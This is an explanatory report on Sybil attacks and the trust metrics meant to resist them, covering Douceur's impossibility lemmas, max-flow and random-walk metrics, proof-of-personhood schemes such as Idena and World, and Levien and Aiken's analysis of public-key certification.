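# Sybil attacks and the limits of attack-resistant trust metrics

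## What is a Sybil attack, and what does a trust metric compute?

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many fake identities to gain influence that should belong to many separate participants. Online polls, file-sharing networks and review sites are vulnerable because they count accounts as if each belonged to a different person. Trust metrics are one family of defences. They compute which accounts to accept based on who vouches for whom.

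New Zealand's Bird of the Year vote, run by the conservation organisation Forest & Bird, suffered a small and fairly harmless attack of this kind in November 2020. The rules allowed one vote per email address, and somebody used fake addresses to cast more than 1,500. This briefly put the little spotted kiwi at the top of the leaderboard, as CNN reported in *New Zealand discovers 1,500 fraudulent votes ... in an election on birds* (2020). The fakes were only about 4 per cent of the roughly 35,000 votes cast by then, but they were enough to take the lead because the rest were split among dozens of birds.

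The scrutineers caught the fraud because all the votes came from a single internet address in Auckland. They were partly lucky, since a more patient cheat could have spread the votes over many addresses and many days. Such an attack also has no natural size limit. In 2023 one person cast 40,000 votes for the eastern rockhopper penguin, according to Scoop's *Bird Of The Century Winner Announced*, and the organisers threw them all out. The whole 2020 contest drew 55,583 votes, according to Scoop's count at the time.

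### Entities and identities

The rule failed because an email address is not the same as a voter. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research set out the terms that the field still uses for this difference. An entity is the real party that acts, such as a person, a company or a machine. An identity is what others see of it, such as an account, a public key or a name. A Sybil is an extra identity controlled by an entity that already has one.

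The name comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur credits Brian Zill with suggesting it. An older word for the same practice, "pseudospoofing", came from L. Detweiler on the Cypherpunks mailing list, but it never became as common.

Douceur was concerned with redundancy in peer-to-peer systems, where the members' own computers do the work of a central server. These systems often keep copies of a file on several machines so that losing one does no harm, or split private data among several so that no single machine holds all of it. Suppose each machine loses its files one time in ten. Three independent machines will all fail together one time in a thousand. But if the three names belong to one machine, the risk is still one in ten, and the file's owner cannot tell. Voting has the same weakness, because a majority of identities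 is evidence of what most participants want only if the identities belong to different participants.

An entity can have many identities without carrying out an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found roughly 17,000 humans behind the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A person may have good reason to run 88 agents, but problems start when somebody counts their agreement as 88 separate opinions.

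One remedy is a central authority that checks everybody. Douceur argued that without such an authority the attack is always possible, except under assumptions too strong for any large system. He also considered letting established identities vouch for new ones, and warned that this can fail in the same way. Trust metrics are attempts to make vouching safe enough to use.

### The trust graph

A vouch is a statement by one identity that another is genuine or trustworthy. A trust graph shows each identity as a point (a node) and each vouch as an arrow (an edge). A trust metric is a rule that takes this graph and returns either a list of identities to accept or a score for each identity. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, describes the aim as automating word-of-mouth reputation by combining the local judgements of members, who each know only a few others, into a judgement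 of everyone. The calculation usually starts from a seed, which is one or more identities that the operators already trust.

Ruderman sorts the nodes into good, confused and bad. Good nodes behave well and have vouched for nobody under the attacker's control. Confused nodes also behave well, but have vouched for one of the attacker's identities. In the example from Levien (2004), *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, the node's owner believed a forged email from a supposed friend. Bad nodes are the attacker's own. A link between a confused node and a bad one is called an attack edge. Most of the theory relies on the fact that attackers can add as many vouches as they like among their own identities with almost no effort, but can only get an attack edge through somebody else's mistake.

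A small example graph shows how the metrics behave. The seed S vouches for A and B. A vouches for C, and B vouches for both C and D. The attacker has tricked D into vouching for a node M, and M vouches for 1,000 Sybils.

| Identity | Who is behind it | Vouches for | Steps from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | honest, the seed | A, B | 0 |
| A | honest | C | 1 |
| B | honest | C, D | 1 |
| C | honest | nobody | 2 |
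| D | honest but confused | M | 2 |
| M | the attacker | the 1,000 Sybils | 3 |
| 1,000 Sybils | the attacker | nobody, at first | 4 |

The trust metric that Levien calls the simplest accepts everyone reachable from the seed through a chain of vouches. In the example, the chain runs from S to B to D to M and on to every Sybil. The metric accepts the five honest identities and all 1,001 of the attacker's, so a single mistaken vouch gives the attacker 99.5 per cent of the membership.

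Levien adds that the danger grows with the community, because every new member is one more person to fool. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five members and above 99 per cent with 500.

Limiting the length of the chain is only a partial defense. If the metric accepts only nodes within two steps of S, it keeps out M and the Sybils, but it also keeps out any honest newcomer whom C vouched for. With a limit of four steps, it accepts M and the Sybils again. Ruderman's general condition is that, for a limit of k steps, an attacker needs one confused node at distance k − 2 or less. The first bad node is then within k − 1 steps of S, and every node it vouches for is within k.

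### Why counting vouches fails, and why a seed is necessary

Requiring more than one vouch does not stop the attack, because the attacker can make the Sybils vouch for each other. In the example, C has two vouches, while A, B, D, M and each Sybil have one, so a threshold of two would initially exclude the Sybils, along with A, B and D. Once the Sybils vouch for each other, each has 1,000 vouches, 999 from other Sybils and one from M, far more than any honest identity in the graph. Konjevod, writing on peer-to-peer networks, draws the same conclusion about reputation in general, that an entity able to create identities can also create their reputations, which makes those reputations meaningless.

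A metric could count only vouches from identities it has already accepted. With a threshold of one vouch, this is the same as reachability. With a threshold of two, the metric rejects M, but it also rejects A and B, because only S vouches for them. C and D then have no accepted vouchers, so only the seed is accepted. In a denser graph more honest members would pass, but an attacker who got two identities past the threshold could use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur proved that every fixed threshold has this weakness.

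A metric with no seed cannot distinguish an honest community from a copy of it. Suppose that the attacker ignores D and creates new identities S′, A′, B′, C′ and D′, with S′ vouching for A′ and B′, A′ for C′, and so on, exactly as in the original. A rule that uses only the pattern of vouches must give S′ the same score as S, and C′ the same score as C. Ruderman concludes that an attack-resistant metric must have a trusted seed, and the argument has a formal version for reputation scores. The seed adds knowledge from outside the graph, namely that somebody has reason to trust S and no reason to trust S′, so the output can be no better than the choice of seed.

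### Maximum flow and random walks

Reachability fails because it doesn't limit how much trust can pass along a chain. The better metrics limit this amount, mainly in two ways.

The first treats vouches as pipes of limited width. For example, a source feeds two junctions, x and y, through pipes that can carry 3 and 4 litres a second. A pipe that can carry 1 litre a second leads from x to the destination, and one that can carry 2 leads there from y. The maximum flow, the most that can get from source to destination, is 3 litres a second, and widening the first two pipes would not increase it.

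A cut is any division of the points into two groups with the source in one and the destination in the other. Its capacity is the total width of the pipes that lead from the source's group to the destination's. This little network has four cuts:

- the source alone against the rest: 3 + 4 = 7
- the source and x against the rest: 4 + 1 = 5
- the source and y against the rest: 3 + 2 = 5
- the source, x and y against the destination: 1 + 2 = 3

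In every network, the smallest cut capacity equals the maximum flow. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem. The flow cannot exceed the capacity of any cut, because all the water has to cross every cut. When the flow is at its maximum, one extra drop from the source cannot reach the destination, even with rerouting. The points it can reach form one side of a cut. Every pipe leading out of this group must be full, and no water can be flowing back into it, or the drop could get further. The flow therefore equals the capacity of this cut.

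To apply this to a trust graph, we divide it into the honest nodes and the attacker's nodes. Every arrow from an honest node to one of the attacker's is an attack edge. The example has one, from D to M. If each vouch carries one unit of trust, M and its 1,000 Sybils can receive one unit in total, and adding another million Sybils would not increase that total.

The flow limits the size of the attack only if the metric computes it for all the identities at once. If the metric computed a separate flow from S to each identity, every Sybil would receive one unit, the same as honest D, and no threshold could admit D and keep the Sybils out.

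The other method uses a random walk, a path that moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. On the example graph, the walk starts at S and follows vouches. It goes first to A or B with equal probability. From A it can only go to C, and from B it goes to C or D with equal probability. After two steps it is therefore at C with probability 3/4 and at D with probability 1/4. It stops at C, since C vouches for nobody, but from D it continues to M.

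So one walk in four reaches the attacker, however many Sybils M has. The Sybils share that probability, so the next step lands on any particular one of them with probability 1/4,000. Ruderman uses the same observation to analyse PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. If no walk starts at a bad node, the first bad node on any walk must come directly after a confused one.

Which member the attacker fools matters more for the random walks than for the flow. If C had made the mistake instead of D, three walks in four would have ended up with the attacker, but the flow across the cut would still have been one unit.

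### Attack-resistant and Sybilproof

In this report, a metric is attack-resistant if the vouches an attacker has won from honest users limit the attacker's gain, however many Sybils the attacker makes. Reachability fails this test. Ruderman admits that the term has no agreed definition, and writers differ on how tight the limit must be. Levien measures the effort an attack takes, for instance in added vouches, and calls it a catastrophic failure when an attack that takes fairly little effort gets about as many bad claims accepted as there are good ones. Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* is stricter, and counts it as a failure when the attacker's gain grows with the square of the effort.

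A metric is Sybilproof if no entity can gain anything by creating Sybils, which is a stricter requirement than attack resistance. Suppose a metric admits up to ten of the attacker's identities for each attack edge. In the example, it would admit ten whether M had 1,000 Sybils or a million, so it is attack-resistant. But M alone would count as only one member, and whoever is behind M can raise that to ten by creating nine Sybils, so the metric is not Sybilproof.

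The right standard depends on the use. A discussion forum can tolerate ten spammers, but a system that pays a reward for each accepted identity gives every member, including those who would otherwise behave, a reason to open nine more accounts. Whether a useful metric can be Sybilproof depends on what counts as a gain and on whether the metric treats all identities alike. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that certain asymmetric mechanisms are Sybilproof, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note in a 2021 paper. A metric with a seed is asymmetric in this sense because it treats some identities differently from the rest.

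Both standards are easy to meet if nothing else matters. Ruderman points out that a metric that accepts only the seed is attack-resistant. It is also Sybilproof, but it leaves every decision about whom to trust to whoever picks the seed. A limit on fake members is therefore meaningful only when considered together with the number of honest members the metric accepts.

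## Can a newcomer's identity be checked without a central authority?

Vouching would matter less if each participant could directly test which newcomers were copies. Douceur concluded that such testing fails in any large open system. His argument consists of four short lemmas, each proved in a few sentences.

### Douceur's model

The model has two kinds of entity. A correct entity follows the system's rules and presents one identity. A faulty entity can do anything its resources allow, including presenting several. One correct entity, the local entity, has to decide which identities to accept. Ideally it would accept all the legitimate ones and no counterfeits.

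All entities communicate over a broadcast network that delivers every message to everybody within a bounded time. Nobody can block messages or break standard cryptography. An identity can therefore be a public key, which others can recognise across messages but cannot forge. But one machine can generate a thousand keys as easily as one. These generous assumptions strengthen the result, because an attack that works under them would also work in a less secure network.

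Douceur's model has no direct links between entities. If the local entity had a separate cable to each of two machines, it would know they were different machines, but Douceur counts this as centrally supplied identification. Without such links, the local entity can learn about a newcomer from a trusted agency, its own tests or other entities. Douceur excludes the agency and examines what the local entity can learn from the other two sources.

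### Testing newcomers directly

Two entities can prove to a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. So a test has to use up some resource, but still be easy enough for the weakest machine the system is meant to admit to pass.

Under Lemma 1, an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine can present ρ identities, rounded down. The weakest machine can pass the test once, so a machine with 50 times those resources can pass it 50 times at once. A harder test would not help, because it would shut out the weakest machine.

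This is the least an attacker can get. A well-designed test also makes it the most, and Douceur describes three:

- **Communication.** The local entity broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time. A machine with a slow connection can send only so many.
- **Storage.** The local entity sends each identity a large block of data that cannot be compressed. It keeps a few small excerpts and later asks for them back.
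- **Computation.** The local entity sends a random number y. The identity has to find x and z such that a hash of x, y and z together ends in n zeros. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of bits, so the only method is trial and error. With n = 20 this takes about a million attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one.

Unless the local entity tests all identities at the same time, one faulty entity can present any number of them (Lemma 2). The attacker passes the test under one name, then reuses the same resources to pass it under another. If a puzzle takes the weakest machine one minute to solve, that machine can acquire 1,440 identities a day.

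Douceur considers this problem insurmountable for bandwidth and computing speed, because a test of either shows only what a machine could do at that moment. With storage, the local entity can keep asking for new excerpts and drop any identity that fails to produce them, so the attacker has to hold all the blocks at once. But honest members then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they belong. Douceur suggests filling the blocks with useful encrypted data so that the space isn't wasted.

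### Letting accepted identities vouch for others

No member of a large system can test every other member, so the local entity might also accept any identity vouched for by q identities it has already accepted.

If a newcomer is accepted whenever q accepted identities vouch for it, a group of faulty entities can present any number of identities under either of two conditions (Lemma 3). The group must have at least q members, or its combined resources must equal those of q minimal machines plus one more for each member. In the first case, q members each pass the direct test once, which gives the group q accepted identities. In the second, a smaller group has enough resources to obtain q accepted identities by Lemma 1. Those identities can then vouch for as many others as the group likes.

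Suppose q = 3, so three accepted identities must vouch for a new one, and one faulty machine has four times the minimum resources. It passes the test under three names, and could pass under a fourth. The three names then vouch for a million more, none of which ever takes a test. The "one more for each member" in the lemma allows for rounding, because two machines that each have 1.9 times the minimum have 3.8 times the minimum between them, but each can present only one identity.

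The problem gets worse as the system grows. If one member in a hundred is faulty, a system of 300 has three faulty members, enough to defeat a threshold of three even if none of them has unusual resources.

**Lemma 4 states that if honest entities test newcomers at different times, even a minimal attacker can present as many identities as the number of honest entities divided by q, rounded down.** With q = 3 again and 300 honest testers who do not coordinate, the attacker can divide the testers into 100 groups of three. It presents one identity to the first group, passes their tests, then presents a new identity to the second group, and so on. Although no tester lies or makes a mistake, each of the 100 identities ends up with three honest vouchers, so the local entity accepts them all.

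If these 100 identities can vouch for others, the attacker can add an unlimited number of identities, as in Lemma 3. Even if they can't, four such attackers would have 400 identities and could outvote the 300 honest ones.

The remedy is for all the testers to test at once, but then an honest newcomer has to satisfy 300 of them simultaneously. In a communication test, a single broadcast reply is enough, at least in the model. In a computation test, the newcomer can join all 300 random numbers into one string and solve a single puzzle containing it. If an attacker reused that solution for several fake identities, a tester would notice the repeated string. Storage tests can't be combined this way, because space that holds one tester's data cannot also hold another's.

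| Test | Can a tester keep checking after admission? | Can a newcomer satisfy many testers at once? | What defeats it, apart from unequal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | No | Yes in the model, less easily on a real network | Lemma 2: newcomers arrive at different times |
| Storage | Yes, but it ties up most of a member's space | Probably not | Lemma 4: testers cannot all test at once |
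| Computation | No | Yes, by combining the puzzles | Lemma 2: newcomers arrive at different times |

Lemma 1 weakens all three tests, since some machines are always much more powerful than others.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Without an authority, the local entity can be sure only if three conditions hold. All entities must have nearly the same resources, every entity must test all identities at the same time, and q must be larger than the number of faulty entities in the system. Douceur claims that no large distributed system can meet these conditions. His claim is a judgement about real systems, not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for a network that admits both phones and data centres and lets people join at any hour.

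He also pointed out that many systems rely implicitly on a central authority. CFS, a cooperative storage system, named machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses. A change made for other reasons can undermine such a system. Douceur's example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have undone much of the central allocation CFS relied on. The Bird of the Year scrutineers also relied implicitly on ICANN when they caught the fake votes.

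The result concerns telling identities apart, not how much harm undetected Sybils can do, which depends on what the system lets each identity do. Levien objected that people had used attacks on weak trust metrics "to argue (incorrectly) that a centralized identity service is needed", and cited Douceur's paper as the example. He agreed that a metric fails if it judges each identity separately, as the rule of q vouchers does. But he argued that a metric that evaluates the whole graph together can strictly limit how many hostile identities get in, even though it cannot keep out any particular one.

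Douceur and Levien can both be right because they answer different questions. Levien's metric doesn't certify that two accepted identities belong to different entities, so it isn't a counterexample to Douceur's lemmas. But the need for a central identity service doesn't follow from the lemmas, because they don't rule out a limit on the total number of Sybils. Levien's metric also uses information that Douceur's model leaves out, which is what honest people know about each other. The metric still has a small central element, because the operators of Levien's website, Advogato, fixed the seed in the software. Levien admitted that this was a concern.

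Which result matters more depends on the application. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, point out that two identities are enough to attack anonymity in Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. A limit of ten Sybils could be enough for a forum but would not prevent this attack.

Levine and colleagues also point out that Douceur showed a trusted authority could stop the attack but gave no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity. In practice, they write, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. About half of the 90 papers they surveyed either recommended certification or offered no solution.

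### Charging for identities

One response is to base influence on resources instead of the number of identities. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, a participant's influence is proportional to the computing power it contributes. Under proof of stake, influence is proportional to the money a participant has locked up in the system. Splitting the same computers or coins among 100 identities leaves their owner's total influence unchanged, so creating Sybils brings no advantage.

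These systems build the inequality in Lemma 1 into their rules, so a participant with fifty times the resources gets fifty times the weight. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of AI models that rank one another's answers, objects that both methods favour participants with more capital. That may be acceptable for a payment ledger, but in a bird election it would let whoever owned the most computers decide the result.

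Another approach keeps one vote per identity but makes each identity cost something. Levine and colleagues found that recurring fees deter attackers better than one-time fees. At $5 each, 1,000 Sybils cost $5,000 with a one-time fee, but $120,000 over two years with a monthly fee. Computing power is a poor recurring fee because most of its cost is buying the machine, which the attacker can reuse. *Identity Amortization* (2026) takes up this problem and examines what each additional identity actually costs when a system admits identities in return for resources.

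Websites have tried making newcomers solve puzzles, known as CAPTCHAs, that were meant to require human attention. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that a market was selling solved puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand by 2010, and that programs can now solve them too. Even a puzzle that only humans could solve would not show that each newcomer is a different person, because one person can solve many.

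### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood aims to give each human being exactly one identity. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) separates this from everyday identity, which distinguishes people by their attributes or affiliations. Personhood gives every real person the same right to take part, whatever those attributes are. One method the paper considers is the pseudonym party, where people gather in person at a fixed time and each receives one anonymous token.

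Physical presence is a clever choice of resource in Douceur's terms. Everybody has one body, so the ratio in Lemma 1 is one, and nobody can attend two parties at once, which deals with Lemma 2. But someone still has to stop the organisers from handing out extra tokens. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews protocols of this kind with that difficulty in mind.

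Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to hold such a gathering online. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report that bots failed to pass between August 2019 and May 2022. They estimate, from anecdotes, that even an unusually quick person could maintain no more than two or three accounts.

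Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked up 20 per cent of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, but doing so cancelled the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

Power in Idena still became concentrated. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every few weeks, and some participants began paying others to take the tests and hand over their keys. Because the buyers had a continuing arrangement with the people who kept the accounts valid, they did not need to own the accounts outright. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts and received almost half the rewards. Three of these entities controlled about 19 per cent of the accounts.

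Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure. Their study shows that confirming a unique human behind each account is not enough, because what matters is who controls the account, and Idena's test could not detect that. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states more generally that a credential tied to a person limits Sybils only to the extent that people cannot resell or share it and automated agents cannot generate it.

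More frequent checks would not remove this weakness. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) argues that a single check gives little protection over time, much as in Lemma 2, and proposes tasks that demand continuous human effort. This would raise an attacker's wage costs, but Idena already rechecked everyone every few weeks, and the paid participants still attended. The proposal also needs tasks that AI systems cannot do, and the history of CAPTCHAs gives little reason to expect AI systems to remain unable to do them.

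### World and its iris scans

The largest deployment, World (formerly Worldcoin), uses iris scans instead of puzzles. It scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb and turns the scan into a code. World retains some access to users' data to tell whether someone has already enrolled, according to Engadget's *Sam Altman's eyeball-scanning ID technology debuts in the US*, and gives new users some of its cryptocurrency. An executive of the company behind World said in April 2026 that 18 million people had enrolled, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*.

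That is the company's own count. Biometric Update lists bans or enforcement action against the project in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. By June 2026 the company had announced layoffs and planned to cut back in most of its markets and charge the apps that use its checks, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. In October it launched a service that lets banks connect an AI agent to the verified person who delegates tasks to it, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*.

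Matt Moynahan, who runs the security firm GetReal, objected that the Orb verifies a person only at one point in time. World replied that its newer software can confirm that the same person is still present during a session. This makes it harder to hand an account to someone else, but it doesn't stop a verified person from following the instructions of someone who pays them. The scanner may also be insecure. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's white paper, in which the company expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise some Orbs.

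### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let somebody prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed the term in *Personhood credentials* (2024) and set two requirements. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must appear at each service under a separate pseudonym that the issuer and the services cannot link to the holder's activity elsewhere, even by working together.

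Suppose a government issues one credential to each person with a tax number. To join a forum, the holder sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The forum learns that the newcomer holds a valid credential and sees a pseudonym that works only there. The same person always has the same pseudonym on that forum, so the forum can refuse a second account and keep a banned person from rejoining.

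Adler and colleagues base the proposal on their belief that AI systems cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. It doesn't avoid Douceur's conclusion, since the issuer is a trusted authority. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, likewise have trusted authorities attest that a person is unique. The cryptography adds privacy from those authorities. Adler and colleagues would like several issuers to exist so that no single one has too much power, but this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts.

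Adler and colleagues mention a credential in British Columbia as a relevant existing implementation. Porcelli compared the available designs two years later and still classed personhood credentials as a concept and a framework that had not been deployed.

The European Union may come closest to providing the missing authority. An EU regulation requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet whose identification data is unique to one person within that state. Porcelli proposes that a person show this data to a single issuer and receive a limited number of tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. A website that receives a token learns only that it is valid.

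The intended limit is k identities per person on any one site within a set period. It does not hold yet, because it needs a wallet that restricts each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, and Porcelli reports that such wallets are not available. Porcelli also allows people to let programs use their tokens, and lists token rental as a threat. Even if the limit worked, an attacker who pays 1,000 people for their tokens could have 1,000 times k identities on a site, each with a real person behind it.

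## How many certifiers must an attacker corrupt to pass off one false identity?

Where no authority issues credentials, newcomers rely on others to vouch for them, so an attacker needs vouches for a false identity. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) calculates how many certifiers, the identities that vouch for others, an attacker must corrupt to get one false identity accepted. If each honest identity has d certifiers, an attacker who controls d certifiers can defeat any trust metric. An attacker who can only trick certifiers into vouching needs more of them, up to d². A metric based on maximum flow comes close to both limits.

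### Keys, names and certificates

Anyone who wants to send Jack an encrypted message or check his signature must first know which public key is his. An attacker who convinces people that a different key is Jack's can read his mail and sign in his name. Levien and Aiken call such a false pairing of name and key a forgery. In a system with a single root key, whoever steals that key can make everybody accept any forgery.

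The alternative, which the email encryption program PGP popularized, is for users to certify one another. Levien and Aiken's model has two kinds of signed certificate. A binding certificate states that a key belongs to a name, and a delegation certificate states that the issuer trusts certificates signed by a certain key. The source is the user checking whether a key belongs to a name, so each user is the seed of their own calculation. The target is that name and key. A chain of delegation certificates ending in a binding certificate connects the source to the target.

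The metric gives the target a score, and the source accepts the target if the score reaches a threshold. Names carry no information in this model, so the metric must give equal scores to targets that occupy the same position in graphs of the same shape. Levien and Aiken also assume that users want to accept most genuine targets, say 95 or 99 per cent. They need a fixed rate to compare metrics, because a source that accepts nobody also accepts no forgeries. The success of an attack is the fraction of all sources that accept the forgery.

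They distinguish two attacks:

- **Node attack.** The attacker obtains a certifier's secret key, for instance by stealing a password, and can issue any certificate in the certifier's name.
- **Edge attack.** The attacker tricks a certifier into issuing a delegation certificate for a bad key. The bad key then signs the forgery, so the tricked certifier is always at least two steps away from it.

In both cases the attacker can create new keys freely, and can suppress existing certificates by blocking their delivery.

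### Why d stolen keys are always enough

Suppose d = 3, nearly everyone accepts Jack's key, and his certifiers are Dan, Fay and Ian. The attacker steals their three keys, blocks their certificates for Jack's real key and signs new ones for a false key under Jack's name. The new graph has the same shape as the old one, with the false key in place of the real one, so every source that accepted the real key will accept the false one, whatever metric it uses.

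The attacker can always find a suitable target. If every source accepts at least 99 per cent of targets, at least one target must be accepted by at least 99 per cent of sources. The proof requires even less, since one widely accepted key is enough.

A metric could resist this attack by keeping a copy of the old graph and rejecting any changes, but it would then reject honest newcomers too. Levien and Aiken consider this an unfair advantage, so they give a second version of the proof, using a random graph in which each key has d randomly chosen certifiers. The attacker does not need to choose victims carefully, and can steal d random keys, remove a random target and use the stolen keys to certify a forgery in its place. The resulting graph is exactly as likely as any other that the random process could have produced, so a metric cannot detect the change.

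The proofs assume that each key has exactly d certifiers. Requiring at least d would not be enough, because most of the graph could still depend on one central key, and an attacker who stole it would fool most users.

### Tricking certifiers takes more victims

An attacker who cannot steal keys cannot make Dan, Fay and Ian sign the false key. But the attacker can create three replacement keys, trick everyone who issued delegation certificates to the originals into issuing them to the replacements, and use the replacements to sign the false key. Once the attacker has blocked the certificates for the originals, the graph has the same shape as before.

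If Dan, Fay and Ian have three certifiers each and none in common, the attacker has to trick nine people, or d² for d certifiers per key. If one person certified both Dan and Fay, eight are enough. Levien and Aiken write the number as αd², where α accounts for this sharing and is 8/9 in the second case. They expect α to be close to 1 in random graphs and hope it exceeds 0.5 in real ones. With ten certifiers per key and α = 0.5, an attacker would need to steal 10 keys or trick 50 certifiers.

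### Metrics that fall short of the limit

If a metric scores targets by the length of the shortest chain, an attacker needs to corrupt only one certifier near the source. Stealing that certifier's key, or tricking the certifier into vouching for the false identity, gives the false identity a short chain.

Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, tried to combine many chains without counting their shared parts twice. In his model a user, Alice, assigns probabilities to statements such as "this key is authentic" or "this person is a trustworthy certifier". Her confidence in Bob's key is the probability that a random selection of these statements implies that the key is authentic.

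Levien and Aiken analysed a simplified version, in which each vouch survives with the same probability p and the score is the chance that at least one whole chain survives. When p is very small, long chains hardly ever survive, so the metric ranks targets the same way the shortest-path metric does. When p is close to 1, the ranking depends on how many chains share no vouch with one another, though these chains may still all run through one key.

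For example, suppose each vouch survives with probability p = 0.9, and an honest target has three separate chains of three vouches. Each chain survives with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.271³, or about 0.98. Suppose the attacker then steals a key N that the source can reach by three separate chains of two vouches. At least one of these survives with probability 1 − 0.19³, or about 0.993. The attacker can make the rest of the route almost certain to survive by running many parallel chains from N to the forgery through new keys. The forgery then scores higher than the honest target, although it depends on a single stolen key.

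This weakness comes partly from the simplification. In Maurer's full model, every chain through N depends on the same statement, that N is trustworthy. If Alice assigns that statement a probability of 0.9 and has no other evidence for it, her confidence in the forgery cannot exceed 0.9.

More elaborate formulas did not necessarily help. Twigg and Dimmock's *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* reviewed several, including one that multiplies the trust values along each chain and averages the results, and found that one stolen key could still be enough to pass off a false identity. For one of these metrics, they drew on Reiter and Stubblebine's *Toward acceptable metrics of authentication* (1997), which set out principles for such metrics and showed how previous proposals broke them.

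### Counting separate chains

Reiter and Stubblebine's *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (1997) counts chains that share no intermediate key and are no longer than a set limit. If a source requires k such chains, an attacker with only k − 1 stolen keys cannot pass off a false identity, because each stolen key can be part of only one of them.

Finding the largest set of such chains is NP-hard for any fixed length limit of four or more, so no known method is both exact and fast on large graphs. PathServer, the web service that Reiter and Stubblebine built for PGP users, therefore used approximations. These could miss some chains but never overcounted them, so their errors made the check stricter. Levien and Aiken argue that the length limit has no benefit. It removes chains to honest targets, so a source has to lower k to accept as many of them, and a lower k lets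 an attacker succeed by stealing fewer keys.

Separate keys also do not guarantee independent judgements. If Dan, Fay and Ian are three names for one entity, an attacker needs to corrupt only that entity. Reiter and Stubblebine note that a computer system generally cannot detect that two certifiers act together, as close friends might, and they leave it to users to discard suspect chains. Maurer raises the same problem for certifiers who belong to one organisation. His model can represent such links, but in the general case the description grows exponentially with the number of certifiers.

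### The flow metric

Levien and Aiken limit the capacity of keys instead of vouches, so a stolen key can pass on only a fixed amount of trust, however many certificates the thief signs with it. The source accepts a target if a total flow of 1 can reach it.

The simplest version gives every key the same capacity. Suppose the source has certified only Pat and Quinn. Pat has certified Dan and Fay, Quinn has certified Fay and Ian, and Dan, Fay and Ian have all certified Jack. All the flow passes through Pat and Quinn, so each key needs a capacity of 1/2 for a flow of 1 to reach Jack. But then Dan and Ian can also carry 1/2 each, so a thief needs only their two keys to pass off a false identity, even though Jack has three certifiers.

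In a random graph, about half the keys have vouched for fewer than d others, so with equal capacities about half of all sources would accept a forgery backed by d − 1 stolen keys. Reiter and Stubblebine's metric is equivalent to this equal-capacity version when it has no limit on path length.

Levien and Aiken solve this by raising the capacity near the source. Pat and Quinn keep their 1/2, while everyone further away gets 1/3. Jack still receives 1, because Pat can send 1/3 through Dan and 1/6 through Fay, and Quinn can send 1/6 through Fay and 1/3 through Ian. A thief with Dan's and Ian's keys can now deliver only 2/3. Stealing Pat's and Quinn's keys would still work against this source, but not against most others, because Pat and Quinn are further from them and so have a capacity of only 1/3.

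Suppose an attacker has stolen m keys, where m is less than d. Only a source that has directly vouched for one of these keys gives it a capacity above 1/d. Each key has d certifiers, so there are at most m × d such sources. For every other source, all flow to the forgery must cross the stolen keys, and these can carry at most m/d in total, which is less than 1. In a graph of 10,000 keys with d = 3, an attacker with two stolen keys can therefore fool at most six sources, or 0.06 per cent, but an attacker who adds a well-chosen third key can fool nearly every source.

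Levien and Aiken tune a second version of their metric to resist attacks that trick certifiers. It gives keys next to the source or the target a capacity of 1/d, and all other keys a capacity of 1/(αd²). Tricked certifiers are never next to the forgery, so most sources give them only the smaller capacity. With d = 3 and α = 8/9, that capacity is 1/8, so seven tricked certifiers can deliver only 7/8, less than the 1 needed for acceptance. Setting α to 1 would lower the capacity to 1/9. The eight people who certified Jack's certifiers could then deliver only 8/9, and the source would reject the real Jack.

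For these values of d and α, Levien and Aiken's comparison gives the following numbers:

| Metric | Keys to steal | Certifiers to trick | False certificates to obtain by trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer, simplified | 1 | 1 | d = 3 |
| Reiter and Stubblebine | d = 3 | d = 3 | d = 3 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against theft | d = 3 | d = 3 | d = 3 |
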